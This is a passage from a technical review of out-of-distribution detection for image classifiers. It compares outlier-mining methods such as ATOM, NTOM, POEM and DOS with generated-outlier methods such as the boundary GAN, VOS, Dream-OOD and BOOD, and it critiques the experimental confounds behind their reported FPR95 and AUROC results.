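Surrounding the ID data takes far more outliers in high dimensions than in two. On a circle, three evenly spaced outliers are enough to put every direction within 60 degrees of one of them. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the same coverage takes more than $10^{190}$ outliers. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so a real detector needs far fewer, but a two-dimensional plot cannot show how many. Outliers that surround a class in a two-dimensional simulation may therefore leave most of its boundary uncovered when the data are images.

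In the two-dimensional simulations, an outlier close to a class is also hard for a detector to classify, at least early in training. For photographs, an outlier can be close to a class by one measure and far from it by another, whether the measure is pixel distance, similarity of content or the model's score. The two classes in the simulation by Vernekar and colleagues also lie 20 standard deviations apart, so the boundary between them runs through empty space. Their result therefore concerns the edge of the ID data and doesn't show what effect outliers between two similar classes would have.

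Image networks also share features across very different inputs, so training them to have low confidence on some outliers could lower their confidence farther from those outliers than it would in a small network on two-dimensional data. The limited evidence suggests that this effect is uneven. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on smoothed noise, which looks very different from photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's mean confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.327 on house numbers, a far-OOD set, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set.

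Training on outlier photographs also does not always improve detection of plainer images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained normally and one trained with outliers from TIN-597, a collection of small photographs that shares no classes with CIFAR. The outliers improved detection on most test sets with new classes but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because the digits look unlike natural photographs.

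## Experiments that select boundary outliers from real images

In a two-dimensional simulation, a researcher can place outliers at any distance from the data. With photographs, boundary outliers have to be selected from a pool of unlabelled images, and no formula gives the distance from a photograph to the edge of a distribution. Outlier mining uses the detector's score as a substitute. An outlier counts as close to the ID-OOD boundary if the current network scores it near the rejection threshold, and as over the boundary if the network would accept it. Mining therefore selects the outliers that the network is worst at rejecting at that stage of training, and these do not necessarily resemble the training images.

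### How ATOM and NTOM choose outliers

ATOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a classifier with a reject class and chooses a new set of outliers before every epoch:

1. Draw N random candidates from the pool.
2. Compute the reject-class probability of each candidate with the current network.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest probability (hardest) to the highest (easiest).
4. Skip the first qN candidates and train on the next n.

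For the CIFAR classifiers, N is 400,000 and n is 100,000, so each epoch uses a quarter of the candidates. The value of q determines which quarter, from the hardest at q = 0 to the easiest at q = 0.75, the largest possible value.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier scores eight candidates and trains on two of them (the probabilities are invented):

| Candidate | Reject-class probability |
|---|---|
| Dog | 0.02 |
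| Wolf | 0.10 |
| Fox | 0.35 |
| Tractor | 0.60 |
| Sofa | 0.90 |
| Forest | 0.97 |
| Page of text | 0.99 |
| Static | 1.00 |

With q = 0, the method trains on the dog and the wolf. With q = 0.125 it skips the dog and takes the wolf and the fox, and with q = 0.5 it takes the sofa and the forest. Dogs are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the dog is not an outlier, but an unlabelled pool can easily contain images of dogs.

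ATOM also uses adversarial training. In half of each batch, an algorithm alters each pixel of the outliers by up to a small limit to make them harder for the network to reject. NTOM is the same method without this step. Both methods rank the unaltered candidates.

Scoring so many candidates lengthens training. Ming and colleagues measured 7.4 hours for NTOM and 5.0 hours for a network trained with the energy loss on random outliers.

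### Mined outliers against random ones

To isolate the effect of mining, Chen and colleagues retrained ATOM on randomly chosen outliers, keeping the reject-class loss and adversarial training. They tested both versions on unaltered images from the six usual far-OOD test sets. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID.

Mining lowered the mean FPR95 by a little over a third on both datasets, from 2.65% to 1.69% for CIFAR-10 and from 51.50% to 32.30% for CIFAR-100. AUROC rose less, from 99.11% to 99.20% for CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 93.06% for CIFAR-100.

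Chen and colleagues ran each setting only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Ming and colleagues trained their own mining method five times on each dataset and found standard deviations of 0.56 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.16 points for CIFAR-100. If the scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments vary by similar amounts, the CIFAR-10 gain of 0.96 points could be chance, but the CIFAR-100 gain of 19.2 points almost certainly isn't.

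The larger gain is strange evidence for boundary outliers, though, because Chen and colleagues used q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which leaves out the hardest half of the candidates. By rank, the mined outliers were easier on average than the random ones. The mining step favoured hard outliers only for CIFAR-10, where they used q = 0.125.

Comparing NTOM with ordinary outlier exposure might look simpler, because neither uses adversarial training:

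| ID data | Outlier exposure, random outliers | NTOM, mined outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.66% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.21% | 36.94% |

But here the loss changes along with the outliers. Outlier exposure used the uniform target with λ = 0.5, while NTOM used a reject class with λ = 1 and a different detection score to match. These differences may not matter much. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost the same mean error for the two forms of loss, and when Chen and colleagues varied λ between 0.1 and 5 in ATOM on CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed between 1.69% and 2.17%. But Hendrycks and colleagues found the reject class less competitive. If that holds here, the table understates the benefit of mining. Running NTOM on random outliers would separate the two effects.

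### From the hardest outliers to the easiest

Varying q gives something like a dose-response test. If closeness to the ID-OOD boundary is what helps, FPR95 should rise steadily as q grows and training moves to easier outliers. Chen and colleagues trained ATOM at five values of q for each of three ID datasets:

| q | Candidates used | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hardest quarter | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
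| 0.125 | From 12.5% to 37.5% of the ranking | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | Second-hardest quarter | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | Second-easiest quarter | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | Easiest quarter | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |
| No mining | Random sample | – | 2.65% | 51.50% |

On SVHN, the results match the prediction at every step, and the hardest outliers work far better than any others. On CIFAR-10, the results match it except at q = 0. On CIFAR-100, the hardest quarter gives the worst of the five results, the second-hardest gives the best, and the next two are practically equal.

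On CIFAR-100, the random sample has a higher FPR95 than any single quarter. This is harder to explain, because the sample contains all four quarters in equal parts, so its FPR95 should fall within their range, as it does on CIFAR-10. A single unlucky run is not an obvious explanation, since ordinary outlier exposure had a similar FPR95 of 49.21% with random outliers. Training on the easiest quarter already gains 13 points, so much of the 19-point gain on CIFAR-100 seems to come from something other than closeness to the boundary.

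The CIFAR-100 figures for q = 0.5 do not seem to have been tuned on the test sets. Chen and colleagues chose q using 10,000 held-out images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and their choice was not the best value on the test sets, where q = 0.125 would have given ATOM a gain of almost 25 points over random outliers. They picked the value with the lowest average FPR95 over four kinds of input, three of which were altered images. On unaltered validation images alone, q = 0.25 had a slightly lower FPR95 than q = 0.5 (34.66% against 35.04%).

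### Training classes hidden in the pool

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result at q = 0 to images in the pool that closely resemble ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Chen and colleagues removed the pool images that also appear in CIFAR, but other photographs of the same classes remain. They describe the remaining fraction as low.

Even a small fraction of candidates that show a training class can do damage, because mining concentrates them. Suppose they make up 2% of the candidates, or 8,000 of 400,000. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about 2,000 of them. A good detector gives them a low reject-class probability, so nearly all 8,000 could end up in the hardest quarter, where they make up 8% of the outliers. They also produce the largest gradients. If the network gives the dog in the example a reject-class probability of 0.02, the gradient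 on the reject-class logit has a size of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and trains the network to reject dogs.

Skipping the first 50,000 candidates (q = 0.125) would remove all 8,000 ID images in this example, but it would also discard 42,000 genuine outliers that are harder than any the network then trains on. The best q therefore depends on how many ID images the pool contains and how reliably the detector ranks them first.

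The SVHN results fit this account, since q = 0 is best for SVHN and a pool of general web photographs contains few cropped house numbers. The results with ImageNet-RC as the pool fit too. Chen and colleagues expected far fewer near-duplicates in that pool and found q = 0 best for all three ID datasets. Ming and colleagues also found that, with this pool, raising q from 0 to 0.125 increased NTOM's FPR95 from 4.38% to 7.21% for CIFAR-10 and from 19.96% to 23.06% for CIFAR-100.

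This evidence is indirect, because changing the ID data or the pool changes more than the number of hidden ID images. A more direct test would vary only that number, and could use the set-up from *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). There, half of CIFAR-10 serves as ID training data, and images from the other half replace 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of a 50,000-image CIFAR-100 pool. Repeating the q sweep at each level would show whether the best q rises with contamination, as the explanation by Chen and colleagues implies.

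Cleaning the pool by hand would avoid the problem but is expensive. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) instead proposes a form of outlier exposure for pools that still contain a known or unknown share of ID images. The softened targets that Wan and colleagues designed for a different purpose might also limit the damage. If a dog image remains in the pool, a uniform target trains a ten-class network to give "dog" a probability of 10%, whereas a softened target keeps "dog" as the most probable class.

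A perfectly clean pool also has a drawback, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). When the outliers come from a different collection than the ID images, a detector tends to learn the differences between the collections instead of the differences in content. The SCOOD benchmark therefore deliberately mixes ID images into the unlabelled pool. Mining with q = 0 would be a poor choice there, because the candidates that a good detector rates as most in-distribution are the ID images themselves.

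### POEM's boundary score

NTOM ranks outliers by how strongly the detector scores them as ID, so an outlier confidently misclassified as ID ranks above one near the decision boundary. POEM, by Ming and colleagues, instead selects outliers near the boundary. Its boundary score, $-|g(x)|$, is highest at the boundary and decreases equally on both sides.

With the probabilities from the example of eight candidates, POEM would choose the fox and the tractor. The dog's logit is about −3.9, so its boundary score is also about −3.9, far below the fox's −0.6. POEM therefore skips many hidden ID images without a setting like q, provided the network already recognises them. Ming and colleagues cite the lack of such a dataset-dependent setting as an advantage of their method.

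The second change in POEM is to draw a boundary at random before each epoch from a probability distribution over possible boundaries, a technique known as Thompson sampling or posterior sampling. Early in training, the boundary is only a rough estimate, and a method that always relies on that estimate may keep choosing outliers from the same region.

To make this practical, Ming and colleagues model the boundary with a linear function of the network's last features, $g(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$. They fit the weights w by Bayesian linear regression, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 95% and 5%. Let Φ be the matrix of recent feature vectors, y the vector of their targets, σ² the assumed noise in the targets, and Σ the covariance of w before any data arrive. The weights then have the distribution

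$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2}\,\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\; \Sigma_p^{-1}\right), \qquad \Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The covariance $\Sigma_p^{-1}$ is small in directions where the recent features vary a lot and large in directions where they hardly vary. Successive draws of w therefore differ mostly in the directions where the recent data are least informative, so the method explores outliers there.

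At the start of each epoch, POEM draws w, scores 400,000 candidates, and keeps the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores. The network trains on them for that epoch, usually with the energy loss. POEM then adds the new features to a queue that covers the last four epochs and updates the distribution of w from that queue.

With ImageNet-RC as the pool, Ming and colleagues obtained these mean FPR95 values on the six test sets:

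| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Energy | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54% | 15.14% |
| NTOM, q = 0 | Reject class | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | Reject class | 2.81% | 17.11% |

The two rows with the energy loss differ only in how the outliers were selected. POEM's outliers gave a lower FPR95 than random ones, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, both more than three times the standard deviation between POEM runs. This is better evidence for boundary outliers than ATOM's larger gain on CIFAR-100, because POEM actually chooses the candidates closest to its estimate of the boundary. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 19.25% to 19.19% and raised the training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours.

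The rows with the reject class show that POEM also selects better outliers than NTOM. They don't show why, since POEM changes both the ranking rule and the treatment of uncertainty. Using the boundary score with a single best estimate of w, instead of random draws, would separate the two effects. NTOM gains little here. On CIFAR-100 it does slightly worse than random outliers with the energy loss, although that comparison again varies both the selection and the loss.

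POEM seems to need a large pool. When Ming and colleagues halved it, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.54% to 4.23%. That increase removes most of POEM's advantage over random outliers, although AUROC fell by only 0.11 points and they call the method insensitive to pool size.

### The cost of neglecting easy outliers

In their original work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues had tried online hard example mining, which gives difficult outliers more weight in the loss. Detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of noise and other images without plausible local detail became slightly worse. They gave no figures for either effect. They concluded that training on hard outliers is not necessarily enough for a detector to recognise other kinds of anomaly.

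The gradient argument predicts this drawback, because a network trained mostly on hard outliers gets less correction as it becomes confident on easy ones.

This trade-off would be almost invisible on the usual six test sets. They contain no noise, where Hendrycks and colleagues found worse detection, and no near-OOD images, where hard outliers should help most. The gains of ATOM and POEM on these sets are improvements in detecting ordinary far-OOD photographs.

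### Hard outliers of many kinds

Jiang and colleagues studied a related weakness of mining, that the hardest outliers may all be of one kind. They divided TI-300K into six clusters, using features from a network pretrained on small ImageNet images. Then they selected the outliers on which a CIFAR-100 detector was most confident. Nearly twice as many came from one cluster as from another.

To test whether such an imbalance matters, they trained one CIFAR-100 network on outliers from a single cluster and another on the same number spread evenly over all six clusters. The network trained on evenly spread outliers had a much lower FPR95. The single-cluster network gave more OOD images scores typical of ID data.

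Neither of these two sets favours hard outliers, so the test isolates the effect of diversity and does not directly measure the effect of nearness. It also compares extremes, since confining training to one cluster is far more drastic than a two-to-one imbalance, and a random sample of the pool would already be spread over all six clusters. The experiment shows that a severe lack of diversity is harmful, but not how much harm the milder imbalance does in ordinary mining.

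Their method, DOS, chooses hard outliers while forcing them to be different from each other. At each training step it does the following:

1. Take a group of candidates and compute their features and reject-class probabilities with the current network.
2. Scale every feature vector to length one.
3. Divide the candidates into as many clusters as there are ID images in the batch, which is 64, with the K-means algorithm.
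4. Train on the candidate with the lowest reject-class probability in each cluster.

K-means groups vectors to minimise the squared distance from each vector to the centre of its cluster. Without the scaling in step 2, long feature vectors, which tend to belong to confident predictions, would dominate those distances. The clustering takes about 12% of the training step's time.

In the example of eight candidates, suppose DOS puts the three animals in one cluster and everything else in another. It then picks the dog and the tractor, whereas NTOM with q = 0 picks the dog and the wolf. DOS doesn't filter out hidden ID images, so it can still train on the dog. But if the pool held ten similar dogs, they would probably share a cluster and only one would enter the batch.

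Jiang and colleagues found that the outliers DOS selected had reject-class probabilities comparable to those chosen by a selection method like NTOM's, but were much more diverse. Comparing DOS with NTOM therefore comes close to varying diversity while holding hardness fixed. With TI-300K as the pool and the same reject-class loss for all three, mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 39.9% for random outliers, 50.2% for NTOM and 24.4% for DOS.

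The selection rules came out in the same order when Jiang and colleagues replaced the reject class with the energy loss, but NTOM fell much further behind random selection and the lead of DOS shrank from 15.5 points to 8.3:

| Selection, best to worst | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DOS | 29.4% | 94.1% |
| Random | 37.7% | 92.3% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 87.1% |
| NTOM | 84.7% | 52.4% |

With NTOM's selection, the detector is barely better than chance. POEM also does worse than random selection here, whereas Ming and colleagues found the opposite with the much larger ImageNet-RC. Hidden ID images are a less likely cause than in the earlier experiments because TI-300K is a cleaned subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, though some may remain. Jiang and colleagues attribute the competing methods' decline to the small pool. A small pool contains fewer hard outliers, so a method that selects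 only for hardness probably trains on the same ones repeatedly.

Two further results suggest that much of DOS's benefit comes from the diversity of its outliers. Detection got worse as Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of clusters, and it also depended on the clustering algorithm. In a test with ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the pool, K-means gave an FPR95 of 20.7%, against 38.4% for agglomerative clustering, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones, and 48.2% for a shortcut that uses only the starting points of K-means. Randomly selected outliers, trained with the same loss, gave 28.5%, so picking the hardest outlier per cluster beats random selection only if the clusters are good. The AUROC values were much closer, between 95.1% and 96.8%, so these differences mostly concern the hardest few OOD images.

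Part of DOS's advantage may also come from learning in fewer epochs. On TI-300K it reached good results early in training, while networks with random or NTOM outliers were still improving when training stopped at epoch 100, so longer training might narrow the gap. Because DOS differs from random selection in both hardness and diversity, the size of each contribution is unknown. Choosing a random outlier from each of the 64 clusters would measure the effect of diversity alone.

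Other methods define diversity by the training classes instead of by clusters. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) covers datasets where a few "head" classes have many images and the "tail" classes have few. For each candidate outlier, the method adds up the softmax probabilities of the tail classes. The network would probably mistake an outlier with a high total for a tail class and one with a low total for a head class. The method trains on equal numbers of tail-like outliers, head-like outliers and neutral outliers, whose totals fall in between.

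The neutral outliers can be easy or hard. If there are many classes and half are tail classes, an easy outlier with a completely flat output has a total tail-class probability of 0.5. A hard outlier has the same total if the network splits its probability evenly between one head class and one tail class.

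## Experiments that generate boundary outliers from the training data

Outlier mining can only choose among the images in its pool, which may contain too few hard outliers or too many hidden ID images. A generator needs no pool because it makes synthetic outliers from the ID training data, and its designers can aim it at either boundary. But nobody checks whether a generated outlier lies outside the training classes. If it doesn't, the detector learns to reject images it should accept.

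### The boundary GAN

The GAN of Lee and colleagues aims at the ID-OOD boundary. The classifier (with weights θ), the generator G and the discriminator D, whose output is the probability that an image is real, all train on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{label loss}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]}_{\text{uniformity loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\log(1 - D(x))\right]}_{\text{GAN loss}}$$

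Here $\mathcal{U}$ is an even spread over the K classes, and the divergence KL is zero when the classifier's output matches it.

| Part | Networks it trains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | Classifier | Assigns ID images to the right class |
| Uniformity loss | Classifier and generator | The classifier flattens its output on generated images, and the generator moves towards images where the output is already flat |
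| GAN loss | Discriminator and generator | The discriminator learns to tell generated images from ID images, and the generator makes them harder to tell apart |

For the classifier, this is ordinary outlier exposure with generated images, because the uniformity loss equals the uniform-target loss minus the constant log K.

The generator and the classifier both minimize the uniformity loss, so the generator can lower its loss by producing images on which the classifier is already unsure. Those images produce almost no gradient for the classifier. Outlier mining, by contrast, selects outliers on which the classifier is overconfident. Only the GAN loss keeps the generated images hard, by pulling them towards the ID data.

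Lee and colleagues tested the method with 13-layer VGG networks, an older type of image classifier. They report the detection rate, which is the share of OOD images that the detector flags when it accepts 95% of ID images. For CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Test set | No outliers | SVHN photographs as outliers | Boundary GAN | Boundary GAN with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
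| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% | 13.2% |

On LSUN, the GAN nearly tripled the detection rate and raised AUROC from 40.7% to 75.1%. But the baseline AUROC was worse than chance, and the classifier labelled only 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With SVHN as ID data, where the baseline was stronger, the detection rate on LSUN rose from 46.3% to 98.9%.

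Training on the GAN's outliers also gave better detection than training on real photographs of house numbers (SVHN), except when the test outliers were house numbers. This is weak evidence about real outliers in general, because SVHN is so narrow. The network trained on it learned to spot house numbers but became slightly worse at detecting the photographs in LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. With a reject class in place of the uniform target, the same SVHN outliers gave a detection rate of 0.0% on LSUN. Vernekar and colleagues suggested that the reject class did worse because of gaps in the generated boundary, but that can't explain this result, because Lee and colleagues used real photographs in the comparison. Gaps in what house numbers cover might explain it instead.

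The diversity term in the last column penalizes similarity between generated images in the same batch. It raised AUROC on all three test sets, but the detection rate on SVHN fell slightly below the rate without outliers. Lee and colleagues considered the gains marginal and kept the term as an option.

One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the outliers' position. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier with the same loss on images from an ordinary GAN, which imitates the ID data and has no uniformity loss. These images often improved detection, but the boundary GAN did better on every pair of ID and OOD datasets. However, the ordinary GAN was already trained, while the boundary GAN kept changing along with the classifier, so the advantage could come from that adaptation as well as from the outliers' position. The results appear only as bar charts.

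### Tuning on the test distribution

Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune β, the batch size and the learning rate. They tried all 126 combinations of 21 β values, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and chose the one with the lowest detection error on the held-out images. They also reported the best test result for each method.

This procedure measures how well the GAN can work when engineers already have examples of the images they want to detect, whereas a deployed detector has to work without them. The candidates for β also included zero, which turns the method back into normal training. Tuning could therefore switch off the generated outliers on any dataset where they did harm, so the tuned results could hardly fall far below the baseline.

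Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method without this help. They took the public code with its default settings, trained a more modern network (a Wide ResNet), and tested a single model on all the OOD datasets. Then they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real, diverse outliers:

| ID data | Measure | No outliers | Boundary GAN | Boundary GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
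| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN slightly improved the average ranking of ID and OOD images on both datasets, but false alarms at the strict threshold rose on CIFAR-10. FPR95 here counts errors on ID images, so its rise from 32.3% to 37.3% does not directly contradict a rise in the detection rate on OOD images from 14.0% to 39.1%.

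Tuning may not explain all of the disappointing results, because the rerun also changed the network, the test sets and the measure. Running the same network under both tuning rules would show how much tuning contributed. The effect of real outliers is clearer, since they improved every figure by far more than the GAN did. Outlier exposure alone had already brought a similar network to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, so the GAN does not seem to have added anything to the effect of real outliers.

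### Off-manifold and on-manifold outliers

Producing outliers near the ID data takes less computation with random noise. But when Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise and used them as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) chose the direction of the distortion more carefully, because they wanted outliers all around the ID data, which the GAN had failed to produce in their simulations. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that, given an image's class, compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it from the code. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the code has 8 numbers and the image has 784 pixels, so the images that the decoder can produce form a curved,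 8-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the 784-dimensional space. Outliers can depart from the ID data in two ways relative to this surface.

Off-manifold outliers step away from the surface. The derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code give the 8 directions that run along the surface at a training image x, and 776 directions are perpendicular to them. The method draws a random unit vector v from the perpendicular directions and sets

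$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v, \qquad \beta \sim \text{Uniform}[0.1,\, 1]$$

Here β is a distance, unrelated to the weight in the GAN's objective. Even a step of length 1, spread over 784 pixels, changes a typical pixel by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes mostly affect the background, so a person would still read the same digit.

On-manifold outliers lie in thinly populated parts of the data manifold. The method fits a Gaussian to the latent codes of each class, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the training images, draws codes evenly from the ellipsoid's surface and decodes them. The decoded images have misshapen strokes on a clean background.

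Both kinds aim at the ID-OOD boundary, and both train a reject class. With MNIST as ID data, Vernekar and colleagues found these shares of OOD images wrongly accepted at 95% ID acceptance:

| OOD test set | No outliers, maximum softmax probability | Boundary GAN | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| NotMNIST (letters in computer fonts) | 13.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
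| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |

The EMNIST result is the most impressive, because handwritten letters closely resemble handwritten digits. The perfect score on NotMNIST deserves less weight, since the researchers used NotMNIST to choose the settings for the MNIST experiments. On all three sets, training with the GAN gave worse results than training without outliers.

In a harder test, Vernekar and colleagues trained the classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as OOD. The autoencoder outliers did slightly worse than both the GAN and ODIN, a score that needs no training outliers. Their FPR95 was 23.0%, against 21.9% for the GAN and 20.4% for ODIN. When the clothing classes of Fashion-MNIST were split in the same way, the autoencoder outliers did much better than both, with 19.7% against 55.8% for the GAN and 29.2% for ODIN.

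Vernekar and colleagues' comparison with the GAN changes both the outliers and the loss, because they train their classifier with a reject class, while the GAN's classifier was trained with a uniform target. Their advantage over the GAN could come from better coverage of the boundary, as they interpret it, from the reject class, or from both. The reject class could matter because their own earlier simulations showed that boundary outliers with a uniform target can leave a network confident far from the data, even when the outliers surround every class. Training one classifier on GAN outliers with a reject class and another on autoencoder outliers with a uniform target would separate the two effects.

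Each MNIST image has 776 perpendicular directions, so the method would need many outliers per image to cover them all, although Vernekar and colleagues found a few to be enough in practice. They tested only greyscale images and left CIFAR and ImageNet to later work.

### From Gaussian tails to generated photographs

Later methods generate feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. In 2022, Du and colleagues introduced Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-probability tails. These outliers are meant to lie near the ID-OOD boundary around each class. A small function converts the energy score of a feature vector into a probability of being ID, and a logistic loss raises that probability for ID features and lowers it for outliers.

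VOS assumes that features are Gaussian, but they may not be, as Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. They also describe several successors to VOS. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS, 2023) drops this assumption and finds outliers by rejection sampling, which proposes many candidates and discards those that fail a test. Li and Zhang (2025) draw diverse outliers from the ID data alone using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores a probability distribution in long steps guided by its gradient.

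Dream-OOD (2023) returned to generating outliers as images. It samples from unlikely regions of a feature space that matches the inputs of a text-to-image diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture guided by a text prompt. The diffusion model then converts each sample into a photorealistic outlier.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, compared most of these methods with their own, which uses a diffusion model too. The figures are means over five far-OOD test sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted:

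| Method | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 80.19% | 77.07% | 48.68% | 89.46% |
| Boundary GAN | 87.36% | 69.21% | 85.42% | 66.98% |
| VOS | 73.98% | 79.48% | 49.02% | 90.03% |
| NPOS | 46.68% | 85.90% | 44.00% | 89.04% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31% | 90.15% | 38.76% | 92.02% |
| BOOD | 10.67% | 97.42% | 35.37% | 92.44% |

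The boundary GAN again does worse than training without outliers, by a wide margin on the larger images of ImageNet-100. VOS helps a little on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on ImageNet-100. The two diffusion methods need no outlier pool, but their gains don't come from the ID data alone, because their image generator was already trained on a huge collection of captioned web images.

### Pushing features across a class boundary

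Dream-OOD looks for unlikely features, and Liao and colleagues object that unlikely features need not lie on a decision boundary. BOOD therefore aims directly at the class boundary:

1. Train an image encoder whose features match the text embeddings of the class names, so that the diffusion model can read them.
2. Move each training feature z in small steps that increase the classifier's loss on its true label y, $z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y))$, with α = 0.015. Count the steps until the predicted class changes, up to 100.
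3. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
4. Push these features across the class boundary and c steps further.
5. Replace the class name's embedding in the diffusion model's prompt with the pushed feature, and generate 1,000 images per class.

The detector then trains on these images with a logistic loss on the energy score, like that of VOS.

Why a feature just across a class boundary should count as an outlier isn't obvious. If it has left "wolf" and entered "dog", the classifier now considers it a dog. The method relies on there being a thin region between the two classes where images belong to neither. An ablation on CIFAR-100 shows what happens when the outliers stop short of that region:

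| Starting features | Pushed across the boundary | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the class boundary | No | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Random | Yes | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Nearest to the class boundary | Yes | 10.67% | 97.42% |

Without the push, the outliers are unusual pictures of the training classes. The detector learned to reject them, and its ranking almost reversed, with the ID image getting the higher OOD score in 92% of ID-OOD pairs. Mining does similar damage when it selects hidden ID images.

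Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between the other two rows to boundary features being better candidates. The comparison doesn't quite vary how close the outliers are to the boundary, though, because random features are also moved until they cross it, so both sets should end up about equally far beyond it. The sets differ in how far each feature was moved and how ambiguous the original image was. Perhaps moving a feature a long way, guided only by the classifier's gradient, produces one that the diffusion model can't turn into a sensible picture. Random features pushed to the boundary do slightly worse than Dream-OOD, which doesn't aim at the class boundary at all, so being just past a class boundary is apparently not enough to give outliers an advantage.

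The number of extra steps c does vary the distance. Liao and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 5 and got the best detection at c = 2, where each coordinate of the feature has moved at most 0.03 since the crossing. They think a smaller c may leave the outlier too close to the ID data, while a larger one may carry it into the neighbouring class. In step 3, they tested keeping between 2.5% and 20% of the features, and 5% worked best. Keeping too few may limit diversity, and keeping too many brings in features from deep inside their classes. The paper shows both results only as plots.

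BOOD beats Dream-OOD by almost 30 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-100 but by only 3.4 points on ImageNet-100, with the same type of image generator and almost the same training time. On ImageNet-100, the best detector without outliers is ReAct, which limits large activations in a normally trained network. Its FPR95 is 41.17%, less than six points higher than BOOD's. All the test sets are far-OOD, so the results don't show whether outliers between two classes help with images that resemble both.

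### Mixing the features of two classes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, did test on near-OOD images. Their method also places outliers between classes but needs no gradient steps and no image generator. It takes two ID features from different classes and mixes them:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1 - \lambda) h_j, \qquad y_i \ne y_j$$

The weight λ is random and lies between 0 and 1. Near λ = 1/2, the mixture lies midway between the two classes.

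The method depends on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier trains well past the point where it makes no errors on its training data. The features of each class shrink to a tight cluster, and the clusters sit at equal distances m from their common centre, spread as far apart as possible. In that arrangement, a mixture of two class means always lies closer to the centre than the means themselves. With C classes, its distance is

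$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{C-1}\right)}$$

With ten classes, this comes to 0.67m for an even mixture and 0.89m when λ is 0.9. A detector could therefore use distance from the centre to distinguish mixtures from ID features.

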